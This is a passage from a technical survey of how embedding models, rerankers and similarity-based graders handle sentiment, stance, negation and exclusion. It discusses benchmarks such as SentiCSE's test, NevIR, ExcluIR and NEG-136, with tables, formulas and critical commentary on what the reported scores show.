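Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *SentiCSE*, proposed a measure of tone called Sentiment-guided Textual Similarity. It works like STS but uses sentiment labels instead of human similarity ratings. The test pairs sentences already labelled as favourable or unfavourable, and gives each pair a 1 if both sentences have the same polarity and a 0 if they differ. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between these 1s and 0s and the cosine similarities of the paired sentences' vectors.

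Take four sentences about a restaurant, two favourable and two unfavourable, and an encoder that responds mainly to subject. The cosines are invented:

| Pair | Label | Cosine | Rank of cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food is delicious / The food is awful | 0 | 0.90 | 6 |
| The staff are friendly / The staff are rude | 0 | 0.88 | 5 |
| The food is delicious / The staff are friendly | 1 | 0.60 | 4 |
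| The food is awful / The staff are rude | 1 | 0.58 | 3 |
| The staff are friendly / The food is awful | 0 | 0.52 | 2 |
| The food is delicious / The staff are rude | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The two pairs labelled 1 and the four pairs labelled 0 have the same average rank, 3.5, so the correlation is exactly 0 even though the encoder has clearly organised the sentences by some property.

A perfect encoder would rank both same-tone pairs at the top but score 0.83 rather than 1, because the labels contain ties and the cosines don't. In a large test with equal numbers of labels of 1 and 0, the maximum score is √3/2, or about 0.87.

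Kim and colleagues ran the test on five collections of reviews. BERT scored between 0.01 and 0.15. They report an average of 0.06, but the five scores average 0.08. SimCSE built on BERT averaged 0.18. Both models are old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. SentiCSE, the encoder they trained for the purpose, averaged 0.62 when built on BERT and 0.71 when built on RoBERTa.

SentiCSE has two training objectives. The first is a variant of filling in blanks. It hides only words that a sentiment lexicon lists as purely positive or purely negative. If x is the hidden word and x̂ is the model's best guess, the loss is

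−log P(x) · δ(x, x̂)

where δ is 0 if the two words have the same polarity and 1 otherwise. Suppose the hidden word in "The food is delicious" is the last one. Ordinary training would penalise the guess "wonderful", but here it costs nothing, while "awful" still does.

The second objective is contrastive. Each training example consists of two favourable and two unfavourable sentences, drawn at random. Training pulls the vectors of sentences with the same polarity together and pushes those with opposite polarity apart. Because the sentences are drawn at random, two with the same polarity often share little except their tone. Training required only about 8,500 sentences from film reviews and three hours on four GPUs.

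An example from Kim and colleagues shows what this training rewards. They searched a handful of restaurant reviews for the closest matches to "The atmosphere of the restaurant is good". SentiCSE returned praise for the food and praise for the staff. SentiLARE, an earlier model trained for sentiment, returned praise for the staff, followed by "The restaurant lacks a good ambiance". Kim and colleagues treat that last result as a mistake. Its tone is wrong, but it is the only one of the four results about the atmosphere. A high score on this test means that an encoder groups texts by tone across subjects, which is little use to someone who wants to separate the two sides of one debate.

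### Tone that cosine ignores

Vectors with a low score can still contain information about tone. BERT scored 0.08 on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. When Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same frozen vectors, it labelled 85% of the sentences correctly, and accuracy on the other four collections ranged from 81% to 90%. As in the two-number pizza example, a classifier can rely on the numbers that vary with tone, while cosine similarity uses all of them.

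Newer encoders show the same split. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026. One measure was the accuracy of a linear classifier. Another was the gap in cosine:

gap = (average cosine of same-polarity pairs) − (average cosine of opposite-polarity pairs)

A third was mean average precision, which shows how well cosine ranks sentences by tone. For each sentence, the tester ranks all the others by their cosine with it. At every position where a sentence of the same tone appears, the tester notes what share of the list so far has that tone, and then averages these shares. A random order would score about 50 and a perfect one 100. These are six of the encoders on SST-2:

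| Encoder | Year | Classifier accuracy | Gap in cosine | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4% | 0.015 | 54.8 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7% | 0.023 | 72.2 |
| Arctic-large | 2024 | 82.2% | 0.005 | 54.4 |
| mxbai-large | 2024 | 87.0% | 0.064 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 91.3% | 0.029 | 64.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8% | 0.034 | 73.6 |

Qwen3-4B has the best classifier accuracy of the eleven models, but it is worse at ranking sentences by tone than E5-large, which is three years older. Arctic-large and averaged GloVe vectors both scored 54.4 on this ranking.

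Some arithmetic helps explain why the gaps look tiny. If all vectors have length 1 and the two classes are equally large, the gap equals half the squared distance between the average favourable vector and the average unfavourable one. Moghadasi measured the share of the total variation among vectors that lies along the line joining those two averages. It ranged from 2.4% to 6.7% in the four encoders with reported figures, so tone has little influence on the cosine.

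The gap is a poor measure on its own because encoders' cosines fall in different ranges. Moghadasi also computed the gap for news topics, which encoders group well, and found only 0.02 to 0.08. A small gap therefore isn't proof that an encoder misses a property. The ranking scores are better evidence, and they suggest that tone weakly influences cosine in most current encoders. Progress since 2022 has been uneven. Harrier-0.6B barely beats E5-large on SST-2 but scores 75.6 to E5-large's 65.7 on a second set of film reviews.

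Some encoders have a setting for the intended task. Switching Jina-v5-small from retrieval mode to classification mode raised its ranking score from 63.2 to 73.8. Moghadasi did not try instructing an encoder to attend specifically to sentiment. Training a small network on top of the frozen vectors helped more, raising Harrier-0.6B's score from 73.6 to 91.8. But the correlation between the network's output and human ratings of general similarity was only 42.4, down from 82.5 for the original vectors.

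### Sarcasm and mixed opinions

Sarcasm is harder to test than plain sentiment because its labels are less reliable. Jørgensen and Breitung (2025), in *Margins in Contrastive Learning*, took each text's 16 nearest neighbours and computed the share with the same label, giving the closest neighbour 16 times the weight of the farthest. Four small and medium-sized encoders scored between 63% and 82% on film-review sentiment. The same encoders scored between 64% and 71% on sarcastic and ordinary headlines, where guessing would score about 50%.

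Further training on labelled examples raised the best of them, E5-small, to about 92% on sentiment and 91% on sarcasm. The average similarity of the retrieved texts to the query, measured with the encoder as it was before this training, fell by only about two points in each case.

But every sarcastic headline in that dataset comes from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and every ordinary one comes from *HuffPost*, so an encoder could score well by recognising each publication's house style. Moghadasi's results are much weaker for irony in tweets, where the labels don't depend on the publisher. A classifier trained on Harrier-0.6B's vectors beat always choosing the more common label by only 4.6 percentage points. The margin was 42.8 points for classifying texts as subjective or objective. The failure on irony may therefore come from the vectors themselves as well as from cosine, since even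 a trained classifier did little better than the baseline.

Mahato et al. (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that how well language models detect sarcasm also depends on the source of the data. The models they studied detected sarcasm almost perfectly in synthetic text but did no better than chance on real human speech, so a good sarcasm score on a single dataset may not hold on others.

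None of these measures works well for mixed opinions. "The food was superb but the staff were rude" has to receive one label, but either label contradicts half the sentence, and the encoder is penalized for representing that half. A fair test would have to specify the aspect, here food or service, as Deshpande and colleagues did for general similarity.

### Stance in tweets

Encoders appear to hold less information about stance than about tone. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested 14 embedding models on P-Stance, a dataset of political tweets labelled for stance. A simple baseline that represents a text only by the tokens it contains, ignoring order and context, got 73.4% right. Sentence-BERT got 72.9%, and the best BERT-type encoder got 76.7%. Models based on large language models scored between 75.8% and 81.1%, and OpenAI's larger embedding model scored highest, at 83.7%.

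The baseline is strong because certain words indicate which side a text takes. Random guessing scored 51.3%, so the encoders may capture some information about stance, but vocabulary alone could account for most of what the smaller ones contribute. Sun and colleagues point out that training data for embeddings mostly emphasizes matching topics or literal meaning, and that standard benchmarks seldom test stance.

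### Training on debates

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to train all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that got about a third of the SemAntoNeg items right, to capture stance. Their data came from Kialo, a website where users argue for and against a claim and respond to each other's arguments. The dataset contained 5,631 discussions and 430,034 arguments.

They made two kinds of training example. A pair consists of two arguments, or an argument and the claim it answers, labelled as agreeing or opposing. A triplet consists of a claim, an argument for it and an argument against it. If D is the distance between two vectors, the loss for a triplet is

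max( D(claim, pro) − D(claim, con) + m, 0 )

The loss is zero when the opposing argument is further from the claim than the supporting argument by at least the margin m. The best version used triplets for the first half of training and pairs for the second.

The labels are a simplification because two arguments against the same claim count as agreeing, even though people often reject a proposal for incompatible reasons. For example, one critic of a tax may think it is too high and another that it is too low. Some replies, such as "I disagree", also make no sense without the claim they answer, so the researchers removed examples whose texts had low similarity to begin with.

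For the test they held back whole discussions, so that the topics were new to the encoder. They then compared the cosines of agreeing pairs with those of opposing pairs. To measure the difference between the two distributions, P and Q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Ghafouri's thesis gives these results, along with the correlation with human ratings on a standard STS test:

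| Version of the encoder | Separation of agreeing and opposing pairs | STS correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Trained through small added matrices | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| All weights trained | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The original encoder gave agreeing and opposing arguments nearly the same cosine similarities. NV-Embed-v1, a much larger encoder that led a major benchmark at the time, also failed to separate them. Adding small matrices to the original encoder and training only those, with about 2% as many parameters as the encoder itself, clearly separated the two sides and only slightly reduced performance on ordinary similarity. Training all the weights separated them further but damaged the encoder's original ability.

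The original encoder did much better on an older dataset of plain contradictions, where the divergence between contradicting and entailing pairs was already 3.5 before training. Ghafouri attributes this to the dataset's contradictions being less subtle than those in real debates. A good result on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that an encoder will do well on arguments people wrote in real debates.

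As a demonstration, Ghafouri and colleagues searched 2.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress for texts close to "Abortion is healthcare", and counted a result as correct if it came from the party associated with that view. With the original encoder, 98 of the 129 tweets above a fixed cosine cutoff were correct (76%), but four of the five closest matches denied that abortion is healthcare. After training, 43 of 47 were correct (91%). For "Abortion is murder", the correct results went from 95 of 141 (67%) to 12 of 15 (80%).

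The improvement is less clear than it looks from the percentages, because the trained encoder also found far fewer correct tweets (43 instead of 98, and 12 instead of 95). Training had shifted the cosines, but the cutoffs stayed the same. Comparing the same number of results from each encoder would have been fairer. Also, 15 tweets are too few to establish a rate.

### Searching for one side of an argument

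A larger study from August 2026, *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measures stance as a search engine would encounter it. Each query joins an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", to a claim. Suppose the claim is that cities should ban cars from their centres. Every argument in the collection then falls into one of four classes:

| Class | Right claim? | Right stance? | Example |
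|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | yes | yes | Shops would lose customers who drive |
| Hard negative | yes | no | Streets without cars have cleaner air |
| Semi-hard negative | no | yes | An argument against nuclear power |
| Easy negative | no | no | An argument for nuclear power |

The main score is Precision@R, where R is the number of positives for the query. If the collection contains four arguments against the car ban, the score is the share of positives among the top four results. A perfect search scores 1 however many matching arguments a claim has. The stance error is the share of hard negatives among those top R results.

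The researchers tested three encoders that accept instructions, before and after fine-tuning. They trained each on triplets of a query, a positive and a hard negative, drawn from 283 claims. The test used 71 other claims from the same dataset, with instructions worded differently from those in training. The table gives the make-up of the top R results, with both kinds of wrong claim combined:

| Encoder | | Correct | Wrong stance | Wrong claim |
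|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | before | 41.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| | after | 82.2% | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Instructor-XL | before | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| | after | 83.9% | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | before | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |
| | after | 95.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The test claims had almost equal numbers of arguments for and against, so an encoder that always found the right claim but ignored stance would have a stance error of around 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B had a stance error of 39.7%, only about ten points better, despite having eight billion parameters and an explicit instruction. BGE-Large had a slightly lower stance error, but only because a fifth of its results were about something else.

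Fine-tuning cut Qwen's stance error to 2%. The improvement carried over to a separate set of 750 claims, where the error fell from 33.5% to 3.9%.

Search systems often try to correct such mistakes with a reranker, a cross-encoder that can compare the query with each result word by word and reorders the list. Qwen3-Reranker-8B removed virtually every result about the wrong claim, but it reduced the stance error only from 39.7% to 38.5%. The error fell from 36.3% to 30.5% on requests for supporting arguments and rose from 43.0% to 46.5% on requests for attacking arguments. Applied to the results of the fine-tuned encoder, the same reranker raised the stance error from 2% to 35.3%. Reading both texts together is evidently not enough if the model was trained to judge relevance to the topic.

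### Topical collapse

To find out which words the encoders relied on, the researchers deleted the words of each query one at a time. For a query Q, document D and word w, they measured the change in cosine:

Δ(w) = sim(Q without w, D) − sim(Q, D)

Relative claim sensitivity is the sum of the sizes of these changes in cosine for the claim's words, divided by the sum for the whole query. If the changes total 0.15 for the claim words and 0.05 for the instruction words, relative claim sensitivity is 75% and relative instruction sensitivity is the remaining 25%. A longer claim tends to get a larger share because it has more words to delete, so the measure is best for comparing encoders on the same queries.

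The other measure, directional impact, averages the change for stance words such as "rejecting" and keeps its sign. Deleting "rejecting" should bring supporting arguments closer to the query, which gives a positive number for hard negatives. It should also move the rejecting arguments away, which gives a negative number for positives. (Deleting a word can also leave an ungrammatical query, which may disturb both measures.)

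Before fine-tuning, the claim accounted for 75.2% of Qwen's sensitivity, and the directional impact for hard negatives was only 0.036, so the encoder hardly responded to the word that stated what the user wanted. After fine-tuning, the claim's share fell to 64%, while the directional impact rose to 0.238 for hard negatives and reached −0.199 for positives.

This shift also made the encoders more likely to return arguments with the right stance on the wrong claim. On arguments that GPT-5 had generated for 150 other claims, the share of such results rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen and from 7.5% to about 23% for Instructor-XL. For example, a search for arguments against a car ban became more likely to return an argument against something else. The researchers call this topical collapse. The term is rather strong for Qwen, since its share of correct results on the same data still rose from 62.8%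 to 84.9%.

They suspected that the training triplets caused the problem, because the negative example always addressed the right claim. So they prepared a mixed set of the same size, with equal thirds of hard, semi-hard and easy negatives. An encoder trained on this set has to reject arguments about the wrong claim as well as those on the wrong side.

They then replaced half of the hard negatives with artificial ones. Natural arguments for and against a claim share few words, about 9% by the overlap measure, so an encoder might learn to separate them by incidental differences in wording. Negating an argument would often produce a false statement, which a large model might reject for being false. The researchers instead used a language model to write counterarguments that accept an argument's facts but deny that they support the claim. "Streets without cars have cleaner air, so cities should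 ban cars" might become "Streets without cars have cleaner air, but that is no reason to ban cars". The new pairs overlapped by about 59%.

On the set of 750 claims, using the mixed data with Qwen cut the share of results with the right stance on the wrong claim from 11.7% to 9.8%, and adding the artificial arguments cut it to 7.8%. Precision@R reached 0.845, the best result on that set.

The two smaller encoders lost much of what they had learned about stance. The original fine-tuning had cut Instructor-XL's stance error from 41.1% to 17.5%, but the mixed data raised it to 31.4%. BGE-Large's error nearly doubled, to 23.2%, with the full treatment. The researchers suggest that these models lack the capacity to represent both topic and stance well, but three encoders of different designs are too few to show that size is the cause.

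Adding keyword search also helped keep results on topic. On a small collection of arguments about brain tumour treatments, where rare medical terms matter, giving keywords a 10% weight raised the fine-tuned Qwen's Precision@R from 0.690 to 0.723. But keyword matching doesn't separate an argument from its rebuttal, and the stance error rose as the keyword weight increased.

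## Search and automatic grading with embeddings that miss negation

Before anyone types a query, an embedding search engine splits a collection into short documents, embeds each one and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the engine embeds it with the same encoder and returns the documents with the closest vectors. The encoder runs only once per query, so the method works for collections of millions of documents. Many engines then pass the top results to a slower reranker.

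"Treatments that do not cause drowsiness" is a hard query for such an engine. Leaflets for sedating and non-sedating drugs both discuss drowsiness, so both resemble the query, but only those for non-sedating drugs answer it. The leaflets that answer it may also word the negation differently. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes separate words such as "not", affixes, exclusions such as "besides", inherently negative words such as "lack", and antonyms. One leaflet might describe its drug as "non-drowsy" and another might say that patients stay alert. A leaflet that lists every side effect and never mentions drowsiness also answers the query, although nothing in it matches the query's most distinctive word.

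Search results that miss negation can be dangerous. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) reproduces a Google result about what to do after a seizure, which listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth as steps to take, although the source page had listed them as things not to do.

### How NevIR works

NevIR tests whether a search model can choose between two documents that differ only in a negation. Weller and colleagues built and scored it as follows:

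1. They took paragraphs containing a negation from an existing dataset, along with versions in which people had removed the negation or changed its scope.
2. Crowd workers wrote one query for each version, which only that version answers. They could not use any word that appeared in just one of the two.
3. The model under test scores both documents for both queries.
4. It gets credit for the pair only if it ranks the right document first both times.

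In one pair, both documents describe how cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins. The first adds "except in the United States and Canada", while the second says the change happened throughout the Americas. One query asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did.

If s(q, d) is the model's score for query q and document d, the model gets credit when

s(q₁, d₁) > s(q₁, d₂) and s(q₂, d₂) > s(q₂, d₁)

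A model that flips a coin for each query meets each condition half the time, so it scores ½ × ½ = 25%.

Many models score far below 25% on NevIR, but a model can score this low by ignoring negation rather than reversing it. Such a model tends to rank the same document first for both queries because of some incidental wording. It then gets one ranking right and one wrong, and receives no credit for the pair. A model that did this for every pair would score 0% while getting half of all individual rankings right.

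The arithmetic of a bi-encoder makes this outcome likely. If all vectors have length 1, the difference between its scores for the two documents is

s(q, d₁) − s(q, d₂) = q · (d₁ − d₂)

The result must be positive for the first query and negative for the second. If the encoder gives both queries nearly the same vector, the result rarely changes sign. The documents' length adds to the problem, since they average about 115 words and only a few of those express the negation. Weller and colleagues found that the two documents' vectors were also nearly identical.

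### Results by type of model

In the 2023 tests, no bi-encoder scored above 11.1%. A keyword method scored 2%, which was expected because the rule about words had removed the clues it relies on. Cross-encoders, which read the query and document together, scored between 22.4% and 50.6%.

ColBERT, a design between the two, scored 13.0% or 19.7% depending on the version. It embeds the query and document separately but keeps a vector for every token, and scores them by

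score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The model finds each query token's best match in the document and adds up the scores of those matches. In every case Weller and colleagues inspected for the older version, no query token's best match was a negation word, so the document's "not" added nothing directly to the score.

These models are now old. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, got almost the same scores for them and then tested newer ones:

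| Type of model | Best in 2023 | Best newer model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1, 11.1% | GritLM-7B, 39.0% |
| ColBERT | ColBERTv1, 19.7% | none tested |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-3B, 50.6% | jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual, 65.2% |
| Language model that reorders a list | none tested | o3-mini, 77.3% |

GritLM was the only bi-encoder to score above chance. The next best, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored 22.6%. GritLM's base model, Mistral-7B, doesn't explain its lead, since another encoder built on it scored 19.7%. Success on short sentences also carried over poorly to search. The encoder gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 81.78% on SemAntoNeg but only 19.0% here.

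Larger cross-encoders did not reliably score higher either. The Jina reranker, with 278 million parameters, scored 65.2%, while RankLlama, with seven billion, scored 31.6%. The researchers suspect that Jina's training data contained more or better examples of negation, but its developer has not published that data.

Language models prompted to reorder the documents scored from 11.4%, for a small Qwen2 model, to 77.3%, for o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. GPT-4o scored 70.1%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 76.9% but lowered that of the much smaller Mistral-7B from 46.3% to 39.0%. Reasoning also helped in *Rank1* (2025), where rerankers trained to reason about one document at a time scored between 65.1% and 70.1%. Stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4o and o3-mini, so these scores do not show what the best rerankers can do now.

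The gap between models and humans is uncertain. Weller and colleagues report a human score of 100%, but it comes from three people who each ranked ten pairs. Someone who gets 75% of pairs right on average would get all ten right about 6% of the time. The official answers are also open to dispute, so even a careful reader may be unable to get a perfect score. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual review of 76 NevIR queries, which found ties in 19 and contradicted the official answer in at least five.

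### Current encoders and reversed claims

Newer encoders still react weakly when one claim in a document changes. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced about 63,000 document pairs. For each pair, a language model rewrote one passage of the original document to support the opposite claim. For example, it changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal to say that the count often remained elevated.

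For the same query, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher than the edited version in 56% of pairs, and a small Jina encoder did in 52%. The scores typically differed by about 0.01. BM25, a standard keyword method, scored the original higher in 69% of pairs, and in 84% when the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

BM25's scores distinguish the two versions better than the encoders' scores do, as Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude, but this isn't evidence that BM25 handles negation. They kept the original search topics, which were not written to request one side of each claim, so the original document is not necessarily the better result. BM25 counts matching words, and it probably scored the originals higher because the edits had removed words that also appeared in the query. The two encoders' results are more informative, since they show that reversing a claim barely changes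 a document's score. The edits were imperfect. One human reviewer agreed that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of a sample, and another agreed in only 58%.

### Queries that exclude something

A query can also name something the user does not want, as in "science fiction films from 2019 besides *Avengers: Endgame*". In *ExcluIR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test from such queries. For each pair of related documents, they had ChatGPT write a query that fitted both, then add a condition excluding the information in one. Seventeen workers checked and corrected the queries, leaving 3,452 for the test. A model gets a query right if it ranks the wanted document above the excluded one, so random ranking would score 50%.

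The best of the nine search methods in the main comparison, a bi-encoder called GTR, got 68.3%, while people got 100%. ColBERT got at most 60.0%, and BM25 got 53.5%. ColBERT's matching rule helps explain its low score. One query excluded the band The Decemberists, but the band's name matched strongly with the document the user wanted to avoid. The word "excluding" matched nothing in that document closely, so it did little to offset the name.

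Something similar can happen in a bi-encoder. Suppose, as a simplification, that the query's vector is the sum of a part t for the wanted subject and a part e for the excluded one. Then

q · d = t · d + e · d

The part of a query that names what to exclude raises the scores of documents about that subject when it should lower them. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) found much the same behavior in four current encoders from OpenAI and Qwen, using them to search ExcluIR's full collection of 90,406 documents. The wanted document was among the top five results for about 94% of queries, but the excluded document was also there for 73% to 89%.

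They reduced the problem without retraining. A language model extracts the excluded subject from the query as a separate phrase, q_trap, and the engine ranks documents by

S(d) = s(d, q) − β · s(d, q_trap)

With β at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 39% to 54% of queries, while the wanted one still appeared for at least 93%. Raising β to 1 nearly eliminated the excluded documents but also lost many wanted ones. The subtraction lowers the scores of good answers that mention the excluded subject in passing, such as a page about a suitable film that lists an excluded actor.

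Some of ExcluIR's queries are artificial. One is a request for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". A page about Dayton would not answer the question, so a user would have no reason to exclude it. The *Avengers* query is more realistic, because the excluded film really was released in 2019.

### Whether training carries over

If training on NevIR teaches a model to handle negation in general, it should also raise the model's ExcluIR score. Van den Elsen and colleagues tested this with four models: a bi-encoder, ColBERT, the cross-encoder MonoT5-base, and Mistral-7B used to reorder lists. They trained each model on NevIR and tested it on ExcluIR, and vice versa.

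All four models improved on NevIR after training on it, the bi-encoder and ColBERT to about 50% and the other two to about 75%. Only the cross-encoder also improved on the dataset it had not seen, whichever of the two it was trained on. The other three improved only on the kind of negation in their training data. Training on both datasets together gave the best or nearly the best results on each.

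The researchers credit the cross-encoder's size and its ability to read the query and document together, but neither explains why Mistral-7B's training did not carry over. Mistral-7B has about 30 times as many parameters as MonoT5-base and also reads the query and documents together. Because the researchers tested only one model of each type, the difference could also come from how each was trained.

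Training also made ordinary search worse. The researchers measured this on MS MARCO, a standard set of web queries, using mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first relevant result. The score is 1 if that result always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The version of the bi-encoder that did best on NevIR scored 0.06 on MS MARCO. A version chosen for doing well on both tests scored 0.20 on MS MARCO and about one point lower on NevIR.

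### Preferring a document and ranking it high

NevIR has a model rank two documents at a time, but a search engine has to rank thousands. A model that ranks the right document 100th and the wrong one 101st passes NevIR for that query, although few users would see either.

Bian and colleagues measured both things at once. For each NevIR query, they combined the results of an embedding search and two word-based searches into one pool of candidates. They then compared several ways of ordering the pool over 2,736 queries:

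| Method | Right document ahead of wrong one | Both queries of a pair right | Mean reciprocal rank of right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined search scores | 52.3% | 10.8% | 0.58 |
| Ranker trained only on NevIR pairs | 56.6% | 21.2% | 0.31 |
| Ranker also trained on other candidates | 54.5% | 15.0% | 0.59 |
| Top 20 reordered by a BGE cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% | 0.74 |
| Top 20 reordered by Qwen3-14B | 77.4% | 59.0% | 0.75 |

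The ranker trained only on pairs chose the right document of the two more often than the combined search scores did, but it pushed that document from an average position of 4 down to 92. Its training rewarded it for putting one document of the pair above the other but didn't require either to rank above the rest of the pool, so it could use signals that separated the pair and misranked everything else. When the researchers added eight random candidates to each training example and labelled them as worse than both documents, the right document returned to the top of the list, but the ranker lost some of its gain in choosing between the paired documents.

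A high rank is also weak evidence that a search engine handles negation. An engine that always put the two documents in the first two places, but in random order, would have a mean reciprocal rank of (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75, the same as Qwen's. A useful test therefore has to report both measures.

Reordering the top 20 results improved both. Qwen was prompted to grade each document from 0 to 4, with a low grade for any that contradicted a condition in the query. This may be why it did better than the reranker in the stance tests, which mostly scored relevance to the topic. When Qwen gave the two documents different grades, the order was right 92% of the time. But in 27% of cases it gave them the same grade, usually the highest, and the original search scores broke the tie. These ties accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. Qwen was also slow, taking about six and a half hours on one graphics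 card. The BGE cross-encoder took about six minutes on the same type of card, although the workloads were not identical.

### Grading answers by similarity

Automatic graders often use the same similarity calculation as search engines. They compare a generated answer with a reference answer and give a higher mark the more similar the two are. An answer that contradicts the reference usually shares its subject and much of its wording, so it can get a high mark despite being wrong.

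Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* while looking for a way to grade long medical answers. They used the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 to compare several sentences, including a model's response, the reference answer and a negated version of the reference. The response and the reference were the most similar pair, followed by the reference and its negation.

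The encoder scored the real response above the negation in this example, but a grader usually marks one answer at a time against a fixed cutoff. A cutoff low enough to accept correct answers in unfamiliar wording could easily also accept a negated reference, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues checked whether different methods could tell if an answer agreed with the reference, contradicted it or did neither. Comparing GTE embeddings gave 23.4% accuracy, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three labels. BioFinder, a language model they had trained for the task, got 89.8%. The test put embeddings at a disadvantage, because a cosine is a single number and can't show which of three relations holds. An older classifier trained on NLI also did poorly, at 27.0%, partly because the answers were too long for it and the researchers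 had to cut them up.

BERTScore, a common metric for translations and summaries, compares the vectors of individual tokens. If xᵢ are the token vectors of the reference and yⱼ those of the generated text, all with length 1, it computes

recall = average over i of maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

precision = average over j of maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

and combines them as F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The search for the best match is the same as ColBERT's, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the reference is "The patient should take aspirin" and the answer is "The patient should not take aspirin". Let the five shared words match at 0.95 and let "not" find no match better than 0.50. (The numbers are invented.) Recall is then 0.95, precision is 0.875, and F is 0.91. The single word that makes the answer dangerous has cost it about four points.

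*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an earlier test in which BERTScore and Sentence-BERT both gave high similarities on 20 pairs of equivalent and negated sentences. In tests with a wider range of edits, most metrics' scores fell for other changes but stayed relatively high for negation. The paper also develops metrics that react to negation.

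High scores alone are weak evidence, since BERTScore values, like cosines, may fall in a narrow range. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) provides better evidence by comparing translation errors that change a word crucial to the sentiment with errors that do not. BERTScore averaged 0.85 for translations with one error in a crucial word. Average scores for the two kinds of error differed by at most three points, both for BERTScore and for two older metrics based on matching words. On a set of authentic translations, however, BERTScore fell consistently as the sentiment became more distorted.

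Metrics that compare a caption with an image have a similar weakness. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023) tested three of them on about 80,000 caption-like sentences and their negated versions. CLIPScore, which compares embeddings of the image and the text, gave correct captions an average score of 0.457 and negated ones 0.450. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many captions, but CLIPScore still ranked the negated caption higher in 41% of cases. The other two metrics did so in 42% and 44%, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

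## Fill-in-the-blank tests of negation in BERT

Researchers can directly test the masked language model underlying a sentence encoder by giving it a sentence that contains "not" and a blank, then checking which words it predicts for the blank. In the best-known result, BERT rates "bird" as more likely than "tree" to complete "A robin is not a ___". Several researchers took such results to mean that BERT ignores negation. Others have replied that the sentence is a poor test because people rarely say anything like it.

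### Sentences from experiments on people

In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Ettinger tested BERT on sentences that psychologists had written to study how people anticipate words. The psychologists measured people's expectations in two ways.

One measure is cloze probability, the share of people who write a given word when asked which word they expect next in an incomplete sentence. If 40 out of 50 people end "She put the milk back in the ___" with "fridge", the cloze probability of "fridge" is 0.8.

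The other is the N400, a brain response that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Unexpected words tend to produce a larger N400. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) gives a classic example: "He spread the warm bread with socks".

People's fill-in-the-blank answers usually agree with the N400, but people can take their time over a blank, while the N400 reflects expectations formed in under half a second. Ettinger chose experiments in which the N400 did not reflect information that people use when they have time to think. She expected such sentences to be hard for a language model too. One of her three test sets covers negation, and the others cover common sense and the roles people play in events.

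The blank always comes last, so everything the model needs comes before it. Ettinger put a full stop after the blank to show BERT that a single word would complete the sentence. BERT passes a negation item if

P(true word | sentence) > P(false word | sentence)

### NEG-136

The negation set is called NEG-136, after its 136 sentences. Of these, 72 are simple statements about categories, based on the nouns in a brain study by Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. Each of 18 nouns appears in four sentences:

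| Sentence | True? |
|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | yes |
| A robin is a tree | no |
| A robin is not a bird | no |
| A robin is not a tree | yes |

The 72 sentences therefore provide only 18 affirmative comparisons and 18 negative ones.

The other 64 sentences come from Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, who had people rate how natural it would be to say each sentence in a conversation. "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy" is one of the natural ones, and "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad" is one of the less natural ones. Each kind provides eight affirmative and eight negative comparisons. Ettinger tested both sizes of BERT and counted how often the true word had the higher probability:

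| Sentences | Comparisons | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, affirmative | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Simple, negative | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, affirmative | 8 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negative | 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
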